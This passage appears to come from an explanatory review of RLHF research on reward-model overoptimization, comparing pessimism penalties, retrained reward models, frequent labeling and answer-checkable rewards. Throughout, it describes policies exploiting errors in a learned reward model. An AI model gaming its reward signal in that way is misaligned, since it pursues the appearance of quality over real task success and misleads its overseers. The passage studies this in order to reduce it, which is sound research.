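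Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Starting each round from the original policy was most reliable, because a policy that had already overoptimized often failed to recover even with a better reward model. This is a reason to use pessimism from the first round, before fresh labels are available to correct the reward model's errors.

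Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. With the smallest reward models, averaging their scores was no better than using the latest one alone, but with 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score worked much better and came close to pooling all the data. Unlike in Coste and colleagues' ensembles, each member learned from a different policy's responses.

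### Tasks with and without a reliable check

Pessimism matters less when the reward model is corrected often. Asghari and colleagues train their policy on the reward model's best estimate with no uncertainty penalty, and the policy changes only a little between batches of 64 labels. If it starts to exploit an error in the reward model, the next few batches will probably contain examples of the exploit. A policy that takes 6,000 steps between corrections has much more time to exploit an error.

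But frequent labels alone didn't make training stable. Earlier versions of the algorithm improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat any response it trains on. They don't establish whether errors in the reward model caused the collapse.

The case against pessimism is even stronger when rewards can be checked. If a program can compare a final answer with the correct one, training may not need a learned reward model, and then there is no reward-model uncertainty to penalize. Someone still has to supply the correct answers, so *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies active learning to this kind of training, and developers acquire answers only for selected problems.

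Many valuable tasks allow neither frequent labels nor an automatic check. An expert may need a day to evaluate a legal strategy, and the consequences of a business plan may take years to appear. Asghari and colleagues expect that as AI systems become more capable, people will find it too hard to compare their responses directly. They suggest that an AI system could explain why one response is better and a person could check the explanation. Until such methods are reliable, policies for these tasks will have to train for long periods against rewards that nobody has recently checked. A valid uncertainty penalty would be most useful during those periods.
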